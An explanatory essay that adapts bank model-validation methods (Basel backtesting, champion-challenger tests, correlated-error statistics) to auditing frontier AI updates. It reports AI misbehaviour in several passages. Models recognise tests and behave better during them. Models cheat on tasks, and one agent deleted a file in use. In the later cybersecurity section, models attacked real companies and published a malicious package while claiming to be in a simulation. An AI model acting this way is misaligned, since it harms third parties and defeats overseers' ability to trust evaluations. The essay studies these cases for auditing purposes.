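Most of a conceptual soundness review also applies to frontier models. An auditor can compare an update with the lab's stated purpose for it, list its assumptions, examine the data and ask what else the developers tried. This doesn't require new science, though the auditor needs the lab's records for much of it.

Bank validators' review of theory does not carry over to frontier models. A validator can read a simple credit formula and work out what it will do with any borrower. A training recipe specifies data, rewards and a procedure for adjusting billions of weights, and nobody can work out the resulting behavior without running the recipe. Two models could earn the same reward on every training task, one by being honest and the other by producing what graders like, and then behave differently on a new task.

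Small choices in the training recipe also have effects that are hard to foresee. Sheshadri and colleagues gave models the same hidden behaviors by training some on documents that described the behavior and others on conversations that demonstrated it. The models trained on documents confessed more readily, even after further training not to confess. Lindsey says Anthropic still needs interpretability to anticipate, among other things, how training will shape a model's alignment.

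Without a theory, an auditor can still ask the lab to predict in writing, before training begins, what the update should change, by roughly how much, and what it should leave unchanged. At JPMorgan, a written prediction would have given the reviewers something to compare with the halved VaR. A lab whose predictions keep coming true probably understands its training fairly well, at least for the kinds of update it has made before.

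## Testing a new version against outcomes

A written prediction is useful only if someone later checks it, as outcomes analysis does. The best-developed form of outcomes analysis is backtesting, which compares a model's daily value-at-risk (VaR) estimates with the bank's actual gains and losses. The same statistical methods apply to frontier models almost unchanged, but labs rarely have outcomes as clear as a trading loss.

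### Basel's traffic light

The standard backtest comes from the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). Each quarter, a bank looks back over about 250 trading days and counts its exceptions, the days on which it lost more than its 99% VaR. A correct model should produce 2.5 of them on average. The count puts the model in one of three zones:

- **Green (0 to 4 exceptions):** the supervisor normally does nothing.
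- **Yellow (5 to 9):** the supervisor generally raises the bank's capital requirement for trading risk by 13–28%, unless the bank can show that its model is sound.
- **Red (10 or more):** the supervisor presumes that the model is faulty and raises the requirement by a third.

The current Basel text, published by the BIS (Bank for International Settlements), keeps the three zones but calls the middle one amber.

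If exceptions are independent of one another and each day has a chance *p* of producing one, the chance of exactly *k* exceptions in 250 days is:

P(k) = [250! / (k! × (250 − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(250 − k)

Adding up the results for each zone shows how well the test separates good models from bad ones.

| Daily chance of an exception | Expected exceptions | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
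| 1% (correct model) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A correct model leaves the green zone about 11% of the time, while a model with twice the intended number of exceptions stays in it about 44% of the time. Starting the yellow zone at four exceptions wouldn't help much, because 24% of correct models would then leave the green zone and 26% of models with doubled exceptions would still stay in it.

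The test is much better at catching large errors. If daily gains and losses follow a bell curve, a VaR figure half the correct size would produce about 30 exceptions a year, enough to put the model in the red zone within about four months.

The Committee knew that the test was weak, so it created a middle zone where the burden of proof fell on the bank. It also wanted banks to explain each exception, because ten exceptions with one cause, such as a sudden market change, mean something different from ten with separate causes. One of its examples of a basic fault was a computer "dividing by 250 when it should be dividing by 225", and JPMorgan's spreadsheet contained a similar error sixteen years later.

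A lab could use the same rule for ambiguous results. The developers would have to explain why a new version had more failures than expected, and the auditor wouldn't have to prove that something was wrong.

### How banks' models did in the financial crisis

*An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) compares the daily 99% value-at-risk (VaR) figures of five large US banks with their trading results. Before June 2007, most of the banks had almost no exceptions (days when losses exceeded VaR), and their average VaR was roughly twice what it should have been. During the crisis, exceptions occurred on 2.7–4% of days at three banks, and on 5% and 10% of days at the other two. A 10% rate is about 25 exceptions a year.

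Over the whole period, though, the exception rate at four of the five banks was not significantly different from 1%, because the low rate in the quiet years offset the high rate in the crisis. A separate test for clustering rejected all five models because nearly all the exceptions came during the crisis, when the banks most needed a reliable figure.

The models adjusted slowly because they relied on three years of past prices on average, so a few turbulent weeks made little difference. A simple statistical model that gave recent swings more weight had fewer exceptions during the crisis, and those exceptions did not cluster. But it used only each bank's past profits and losses, so it couldn't show which positions were risky.

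Other studies agree with the main finding. Tran and Tran, in *Value-at-risk and the global financial crisis*, found that the VaR figures of seven large international banks were "very inaccurate" and that simple models of this kind easily outperformed them. According to *Study Shows Bank Risk-Assessment Tool Not Responding Adequately to Market Fluctuations* (2009), regulators' tests failed to detect VaR models that did not keep up with large market swings. In *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk*, the published version of their study, O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017) found that banks also erred in the safer direction, with VaR too high again after the crisis.

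An average failure rate can hide a cluster of failures in an AI test too. Ten failures in 10,000 answers may look acceptable even if all ten were in Portuguese. The Basel Committee suggested that banks backtest each trading unit separately, and a lab could likewise report failures by language, subject and conversation length.

### How many trials an update needs

The hypothetical assistant described earlier learned to give shorter answers and might now leave out necessary warnings about medicines. A tester asks it 3,000 questions that call for a warning, and every answer includes one.

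The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 3,000 trials produce no missing warnings, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the new version omits a warning in less than about 0.1% of answers. If users asked a million such questions a week, up to 1,000 answers a week could still lack the warning.

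A reported rate of zero therefore means little without the number of trials. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had gone beyond its authorized target in 0% of runs on a new test, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. The improvement is clearly large, but 50 clean runs would be consistent with a failure rate of almost 6%, and 3,000 with a rate of only 0.1%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. (A system card is the report a lab publishes about a model's abilities and risks.)

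Finding out whether an update has made a rare failure more common takes many more trials. For a failure rate that rises from p₁ to p₂, the approximate number of trials needed for each version is:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The figure 1.645 limits false alarms to 5% when the versions are equally good, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. For a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, the formula gives about 18,500 trials per version. The tester would expect about 18 failures from the old version and 37 from the new one.

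| Failure rate | Clean trials needed to rule out a higher rate | Trials per version to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 1,800 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 18,500 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 185,000 |

Labs can collect test outcomes faster than banks, which have to wait a year for 250 trading days. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank, tests changes to its customer-service agents on simulated conversations, running 100 of them in less than ten minutes. At that pace, 37,000 conversations would take about two and a half days.

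The traffic light also works better with more trials. Suppose a lab tolerates a failure rate of 0.1% and runs 10,000 trials, so that a version at that limit would fail ten times on average. Basel's method for setting the boundaries would make 0 to 14 failures green, 15 to 23 yellow, and 24 or more red. A version that fails 0.1% of the time would fall outside the green zone about 8% of the time. One that fails twice as often would fall inside it about 10% of the time, compared with 44% in the bank test.

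All these figures hold only if the trials are independent. A tester who writes 100 questions and has software reword each one 30 times has 3,000 trials, but a model that fails on one wording will often fail on the others. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where *m* is the number of versions of each question and *r* is the correlation between their results. With 30 versions and a correlation of 0.3, the 3,000 trials count as only about 310 independent ones, and the tester could rule out only a failure rate above roughly 1%. The PRA warned banks in 2025 that the independence that standard tests assume often does not hold for machine learning.

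The tester should also set the pass marks before seeing any results, and allow for the number of tests. A lab that runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

### What a trading loss has that a test score lacks

A bank's accounts record a trading loss whether or not anyone suspected a fault in its model. Most of an AI model's failures leave no such record, so testers have to judge its answers directly, often with another model's help.

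An exception also has a fixed definition, which is a loss larger than the VaR. Banks still found some room for argument, because their daily results included fees and interest as well as gains and losses on their positions. This income made exceptions rarer and probably explains part of the models' good record before 2007. The Basel Committee urged banks to develop a second backtest that assumed positions did not change during the day. Basel rules that took effect in 2013 required banks to exclude this income from the results they use to check VaR.

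What counts as a failure is much more open to dispute for a lab than for a bank. For example, people may disagree about whether "ask a pharmacist if you're unsure" counts as a warning. A lab should settle such questions before the test. People should then check a sample of the grader's decisions, including answers it passed, because a grader that misses half of all failures would halve the measured failure rate.

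Finally, a backtest uses every trading day, including days nobody would have thought to test, whereas someone has to choose the questions for an AI test. If they pick hard ones, the failure rate will be higher than in ordinary use and may be a poor guide to it. The PRA found that firms often make the opposite mistake by testing models on clean data and then using them in messy or hostile conditions, which makes the results too optimistic.

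### Does a model behave the same way in tests?

Backtesting assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. A value-at-risk (VaR) formula does, because it gives the same result for the same positions and prices in either setting. A frontier model may detect that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result.

At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*) showed records of GPT-5.2's behavior to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9–100% of records from six kinds of conventional test as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Obvious clues included exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py".

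The researchers also looked for unprompted reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task, which OpenAI calls "metagaming". GPT-5.2 did this in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62–76% of samples from two groups of alignment tests, which look for behavior such as scheming and cheating.

System cards published in 2026 suggest the problem is growing. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. In its June system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that evaluation awareness was significant and "not always verbalized", so counting mentions of testing will miss some cases. Transformer, a publication about AI, reported that GPT-6 Astra voiced much more evaluation awareness than GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it generally wrote out less of its reasoning.

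For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity. A judge gave 43% of audit transcripts a score of 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. A score that high is supposed to mean that the awareness affected a specific choice the model made. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the system card gives little or no information about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without this information, a reader can't tell how far to adjust the other test results.

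*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that shows how one might measure the effect. The author gave two Claude models a task with a tempting way to cheat, then repeated it with an added sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. With that sentence, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result very tentative, and it comes from one environment and a couple of days' work.

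An auditor could add such a comparison to any important test. A large difference would show that the results can't be taken at face value. A small difference would be less informative, because the model may have recognized the test without the added sentence.

### Tests that reached real companies

In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which models that were attacking real systems seem to have treated those systems as part of a test. This is the opposite of the usual worry, which is that a model will behave better when it recognizes a test.

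All four came from cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside firm. In each exercise, a Claude model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did, because someone had misconfigured the environment.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used login details that one of those systems leaked to enter a real security company's database. It wrote throughout that it was in a simulation.

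In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026), Anthropic largely accepted that explanation. It later concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model had written. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same computer output without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to see it as evidence of a real system. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but continued to attack, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

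The other models discounted evidence in different ways. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and decided it was looking at a complete replica. It eventually realized its mistake and stopped, but it usually carried on when researchers reran the episode. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because its name matched the fictional target's.

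Anthropic isn't sure where this behavior comes from. It suggests that models may have learned to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain, because many of their training tasks take place in simulations.

Anthropic's pre-release tests did not show that Mythos 5 would behave this badly. Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of reality and simulation and had no permitted solution, just as OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in GPT-4o. Anthropic has since added such an exercise. In 150 runs of a simulated version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Chance could easily explain the difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, but not the higher rate for Mythos 5.

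It is harder to say what these rates mean for real use. The test software tried to provoke bad behavior, and in every harmful run the model had correctly written that at least some of its surroundings were fake. A model that attacks a fake company might leave a real one alone, but Mythos 5 had already attacked a real company while calling it fake.

Anthropic also had an early hint of trouble when it compared two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when it met a legitimate obstacle. The version trained without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version more usable, so Anthropic released it, a decision it now considers a mistake.

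A difference within the normal variation can still be real. Suppose the old version fails 2% of the time and the new one 3%. With 500 trials of each, a tester would detect the increase only about a quarter of the time. An auditor told that a difference was "not significant" should therefore ask how large a difference the test could have detected.

Anthropic has become somewhat less confident in its overall safety assessment. After the incidents, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

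### Tests built from real use

Testers can make a test harder for a model to recognize by building it from real conversations. Williams and colleagues took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying information, and cut each one off after a user message. The new model then wrote the next answer, and a grader checked it for 20 kinds of bad behavior. After release, the researchers ran the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compared the results with their forecasts.

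This study of about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases is the closest thing frontier models have to a bank's backtest, because the cases come from actual use, the definition of failure stays fixed, and someone checks the forecast. Rates of evaluation awareness in the simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

The forecasts were useful but far from precise. When the rate of some bad behavior changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. Where the researchers could compare the simulation with OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual tests.

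For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation did no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially. An auditor would care most about those categories, but nobody knows in advance which they will be.

The least accurate prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of the error came from differences between the simulation and the live system. They estimate that the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect copy of the live system.

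A more basic limitation is that the same grader produces both the forecast and the result. If it can't recognize a certain kind of bad medical advice, it will predict none and find none after release, so its forecast will appear perfectly accurate. A bank's losses would reveal a similar flaw in a VaR model. A lab could reduce this problem by having doctors or other specialists review a random sample of real answers, though they would need a large sample to find rare errors.

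Models that use tools are harder to test in this way, because letting an unreleased model send real payments or delete real files could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Nubank uses made-up responses in place of any tool that can make changes, which leaves the tools' real effects untested. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When that model had access to the original session, the code and past tool responses, among other aids, a GPT-5.4-based judge could hardly tell simulated sessions from real ones. The judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% without these aids.

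Outside auditors usually can't see a lab's recent conversations, so the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The WildChat forecasts were right 64% of the time about which of two models would behave better. Their estimates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private data. An auditor could use WildChat to make a rough independent forecast, but would still need the lab's data to check it after release.

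Even the best sample of ordinary use will probably miss very rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including one. Testers therefore have to write cases designed to provoke such failures, and those are often the cases a model can most easily recognize as tests.

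## Comparing a new version with challenger models

Banks test a model partly by comparing it with a challenger, a second model that they run on the same cases. They do this because testers can usually tell whether two models handle a case differently, even when they cannot agree on what counts as a failure.

### Champion and challenger

Suppose a lender has used one credit-scoring model, the champion, for several years, and its staff have built a challenger. They could run both on past applicants, but the lender only knows whether the people it approved repaid. If the challenger would have approved 400 people whom the champion rejected, nobody knows whether those people would have repaid.

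Lenders test a challenger model by letting it decide a small share of new applications, say 5%. They choose these at random, because a challenger that received only the difficult cases would look worse than it is. After a year or two, they compare default rates for the challenger and the champion, the model currently in use. If the challenger approves as large a share of applicants and a smaller share of them default, it becomes the champion.

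A challenger can also be simpler than the model in use. The PRA told banks in 2025 that simpler techniques may suit them better where AI brings only limited gains. A bank can't measure that gain without a simpler model to compare against.

For a frontier model, the obvious challenger is the previous version, or the last fully reviewed one if small changes have built up since. A lab has an advantage over a lender in this comparison because both versions can answer every question, while a loan applicant gets only one decision.

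Suppose a tester asks two versions the same 3,000 questions:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | 2,910 | 30 |
| **Old version fails** | 10 | 50 |

On the same 3,000 questions, the old version failed 60 times (2%) and the new one 80 times (2.7%). If the tester had given each version a separate set of 3,000 questions, this would be weak evidence that the new version is worse, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 9% of the time. But because the questions were the same, the tester can look only at the 40 on which the results differed. The new version failed 30 of those and the old version failed the other 10. If neither version were better, the 40 should split roughly evenly. A split at least this uneven would happen only about 0.2% of the time, so the results are strong evidence that the new version is worse.

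### Parallel runs and staged release

In a parallel run, a bank feeds live data to the old and new models but uses only the old model's output. Staff investigate any large differences before the bank switches to the new model. JPMorgan skipped this step for the VaR model that failed in 2012.

The AI equivalent is a shadow run, in which the lab copies a share of live requests to the new version and records its answers, but shows users only the old version's answers. This tests the new version together with its filters and serving software on current requests. A shadow run could reveal a compiler fault like the one Anthropic had in 2025, even if the weights had passed every test.

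Shadow runs work less well for long conversations. The user replies to the old version's answers, so by the third or fourth message the new version is continuing a conversation it would not have had. A shadow run cannot show how users would react to the new version, such as whether flattery from it would make them more reckless. The lab also cannot let both versions send the same email or make the same payment.

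A lab has to give some users the new version to see how people respond to it. In a staged release, it might start with 1% of users, then move to 10%, and then to everyone. If a fault would give dangerous advice to 500 people per week under a full release, it would reach about five per week in the first stage.

The first group should be a random sample, because employees and volunteers use the product differently from other people, though they may report faults more readily. The lab should also decide in advance what would stop the release. Those criteria should include evidence other than users' ratings, which looked good in the GPT-4o A/B test.

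Even 1% of a large lab's users produce plenty of conversations, so sample size is rarely the problem in a staged rollout. But someone still has to recognize the bad answers, and some effects, such as regret over bad advice, appear only after the stage has ended.

The old version should stay ready for use throughout. The PRA suggests that banks develop pre-approved fallback or challenger models because an AI model may deteriorate too suddenly for them to fix it in time.

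### Many banks, one portfolio

Supervisors also compare banks' models by asking every bank to calculate the risk of the same made-up portfolio and seeing how far the answers differ. They can't learn much from the banks' reported figures, because each bank holds different positions.

In June 2013, 17 banks from nine jurisdictions did this for the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013). The capital they would have needed for the portfolio that combined all the simple and complex positions ranged from €6.3 million to €19.7 million. Supervisors multiply a bank's VaR by a factor that varies from bank to bank, but setting every factor to the minimum left the range unchanged.

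The Committee then recalculated VaR using the same length of price history and the same statistical conventions for every bank, which reduced the variation by only about a third. The remaining variation came from differences in the daily gains and losses that the banks had calculated for identical positions.

The EBA's *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) reports on a more recent exercise, which covered 43 banks. The EBA measured disagreement by ranking the banks' figures and dividing the difference between those one quarter and three quarters of the way up by their sum. The average for VaR was 14%, which is what would result if the middle half of banks reported figures between €8.6 million and €11.4 million. The average was 27% for stressed VaR, which uses prices from a turbulent period, and 43% for the incremental risk charge, which covers defaults and changes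 in credit ratings. In the same example, 43% would correspond to a range from €5.7 million to €14.3 million.

Some of the apparent disagreement among banks comes from how they record contracts rather than from their models. In 2024, banks' valuations of the currency contracts in the exercise differed by 19% on the same measure. A year later they differed by 3%, mainly because the EBA had clarified how to record one type of contract. Test results can likewise differ between labs because one lab gives its model more time, better tools or clearer instructions.

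Supervisors use the results to decide which banks to question. They can't tell from the figures alone which banks are right, and the Basel Committee did not try to. An outlier might be the only bank that has noticed a risk. The Committee considers some diversity among models desirable, because identical models could make the financial system less stable.

### Common tests for frontier models

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests they had run on each other's models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*. The tests covered misuse, sycophancy, sabotage and self-preservation. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that no model appeared seriously misaligned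 and that o3 behaved most robustly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including requests about making drugs.

A rival's tests are useful because a lab tends to test for the problems it already worries about. Another lab might have had the sycophancy test that OpenAI lacked in April 2025. But both companies eased some external safeguards for the exercise, so the results describe the models without some of the protection users normally have. The models were also already public. For a rival's tests to help with an update, they would have to be run before release, so either the lab would have to show a competitor an unreleased product or the competitor would have to hand over its test.

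An independent tester avoids some of these difficulties. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, where it publishes new models' results on tests whose questions it keeps private so that labs can't train on them. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

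The cheating rate ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, a gap far too wide to be due to chance in the choice of questions. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, so models from one company can also differ greatly.

Small differences near the top are harder to interpret. The score is an average over the 25 scenarios, so a model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the others would score 0.8%, but so could a model with a slight tendency to cheat in every scenario. An auditor would want the results for each scenario from both the new version and the old one.

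Rates from different tests aren't comparable either. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported cheating by five OpenAI and Anthropic models in its cybersecurity tests. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告* ("Latest safety evaluation report"), gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These tests involved hacking tasks, which give a model more opportunities to break the rules. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also describes its rates as lower bounds, because the AI monitor used to find the cheating may have missed some.

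Running the same tests on several models can also show how much it would cost to exploit a weakness. FAR.AI, a research organisation, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to reliably get past the safeguards of four models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be bypassed for under $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. If the cost fell sharply after an update, the lab would have a clear reason to investigate, even if the new version refused just as many ordinary requests.

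### Looking for differences nobody has listed

All these tests require someone to decide in advance what to measure. To find a change that nobody expected, a reviewer can start with the two versions' answers and work backwards:

1. Give both versions several thousand real prompts and hide which version wrote each answer.
2. Have a language model read batches of paired answers and suggest ways in which the two sets differ, such as "set B praises the user's plans more often".
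3. Give each suggestion to a separate judge, with new pairs of answers, and ask which answer fits the description better.
4. Keep the suggestions that distinguish the versions reliably, and ask people whether those differences matter.

Step 3 needs new pairs because a model asked to find differences will report some even between two runs of the same version. A few false suggestions will still pass by chance. Running the whole procedure on two sets of answers from the old version shows how many to expect.

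This comparison might have caught GPT-4o's flattery without a sycophancy test, and would have given the testers more definite evidence than their unease. It would probably miss a fault that appears once in 100,000 conversations, because the sample would contain few examples or none.

A reviewer with access to the probabilities that both versions give to each piece of text can search more efficiently. For an answer of *n* pieces written by the new version, the reviewer can calculate:

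D = (1/n) × Σ ln(p_new / p_old)

Here p_new and p_old are the probabilities the two versions gave to each piece of text the new version chose. A piece adds nothing to the sum if both versions gave it the same probability. If the new version gave "brilliant" a 30% chance and the old one gave it 1%, that word adds about 3.4. Reviewers can start with the highest-scoring answers, which the old version was least likely to write relative to the new one.

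The highest scores may reflect a harmless change. In the invented update that shortens answers, almost every answer would differ, and the reviewer could miss a dropped warning about medicines among the changes in length. The reviewer could instruct the old version to be brief before comparing it with the new one, so that most remaining differences are ones the lab did not intend.

Some researchers compare the two versions' internal activations instead, looking for patterns that appear in only one of them. This is easiest when both versions come from the same pretrained model. The comparison can help a reviewer decide where to look, but the reviewer still has to find out whether a pattern affects what users see.

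### When checkers make the same mistakes

A comparison can't reveal a fault that both models share. In the example with 3,000 questions, a reviewer who read only the answers that changed would miss the 50 questions that both versions got wrong. Similarly, the VaR models of five large US banks all failed in the financial crisis, so close agreement among them in early 2007 would not have shown that they were reliable.

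Overlap in what checkers miss also limits how much a second checker adds. Suppose two checkers each miss 5% of faults. If their misses are independent, 0.25% of faults (5% of 5%) get past both. But if the second misses 60% of the faults that the first misses, 3% get past both, which is twelve times as many.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the checkers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of faults, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share they both miss is:

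p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁)] × √[p₂(1 − p₂)]

For two checkers that each miss 5%, it gives:

| Correlation between misses | Missed by both | Out of 10,000 faults |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 25 |
| 0.26 | 1.5% | 149 |
| 0.36 | 2.0% | 196 |
| 0.58 | 3.0% | 300 |
| 1 | 5.0% | 500 |

The two middle correlations come from the paper's own measurements. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true. With one method of reading the models' judgments from their activations, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. Pairing models from different families barely reduced the share of false claims that both accepted, from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method the share rose slightly.

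One reason is that a checker's accuracy matters as well as its independence. If a second checker misses only 2% of faults, the pair can miss at most 2%, however similar the two are. A lab should therefore be wary of choosing a weaker checker just because another company made it.

The most accurate challenger models may also make the most similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

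This 60% isn't the same as the 60% in the example above, because it counts only questions that both models got wrong. This is the figure to use when one model grades another by working out the answer itself. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and the grader knows the answers to 800. Both are right on 650 and both are wrong on 150, so the grader will reject 50 correct answers. If their answers match on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, the grader will also accept 90 wrong answers, and the model will score 74% instead of 70%. If they matched on only a third, the grader would accept 50 wrong answers, which would offset the 50 correct ones it rejects and leave the score at 70%.

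Kim and colleagues found this pattern in practice. Graders overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. They underrated stronger models, because a grader can't give credit for a correct answer to a question it gets wrong itself. This is a problem for a lab that grades a new version with an old one, since the old version may mark the new one down where it has improved. It will also pass mistakes that the new version has inherited.

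Adding more graders helps less when their errors are correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge the relation between pairs of sentences, and used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. The adjustment for reworded questions also applies here, so the nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than three independent votes.

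The panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong about one time in eleven. On two similar tasks, the best single model beat the panel. Several of these models are now old, and people often disagree about the kind of sentences they judged, but a test on a more factual subject gave a similar result. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model chose the right answer. Combining several reward models would have the same limit if they tended to make the same mistakes.

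An auditor can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about a pair of opposite claims, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But the method misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so it gives only a minimum count of shared errors.

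A better safeguard is a second check that works differently from the first. Running a program can reveal a bug that two language models missed, and a pharmacist may notice a missing warning that every model in a panel rated unnecessary. Kim and colleagues recommend using known correct answers to measure the error for each combination of grader and model. For an update, this means measuring the error again for the new version, because a grader that was accurate on the old version's answers may be less accurate on the new version's.

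Before relying on two checkers, a lab can also plant 1,000 known faults and count how many both checkers miss. If each misses about 50 and their errors are independent, both should miss the same two or three. If both miss the same 30, the second checker adds much less than its own accuracy suggests. The planted faults should include some from real incidents, since people who invent faults tend to choose ones they already know how to find.

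## Validating the reward model

A faulty grader gives a version the wrong mark in a test, but it does more damage in training because training makes the version produce more of whatever the grader wrongly rewards.

A bank would call the reward model an upstream model because its output feeds another model. When a pricing model feeds a value at risk (VaR) calculation, the pricing error passes through once and usually stays about the same size. A reward model's error can grow during training, because training makes the kinds of answers it overrates more common. A validator therefore needs to know how often the reward model is wrong and how easily training could exploit its mistakes.

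### How comparisons become scores

Labs usually train a reward model on raters' comparisons with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns the scores of two answers into the probability that a rater will prefer the first:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If a concise answer scores 2.0 and a rambling one scores 1.0, the formula predicts that raters will prefer the concise answer 73% of the time. The prediction would be 88% with a gap of 2 points and 50% with no gap. It depends only on the gap, so adding 10 to every score would not change it.

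Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is −ln(P), where P is the probability the formula gave to the answer the rater chose. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose the concise answer and 1.31 if the rater chose the rambling one, so a less probable choice changes the scores more.

### What to check before training

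A reward model averages out raters' random slips but learns their consistent mistakes, so a review should begin by checking who labelled the data. Raters without medical training, for example, may consistently overlook a missing warning about a medicine. A lab could ask pharmacists to label some of the same pairs of answers. If the raters agree with the pharmacists on 95% of ordinary pairs but only 55% of pairs where one answer lacks a necessary warning, the reward model has probably learned very little about warnings.

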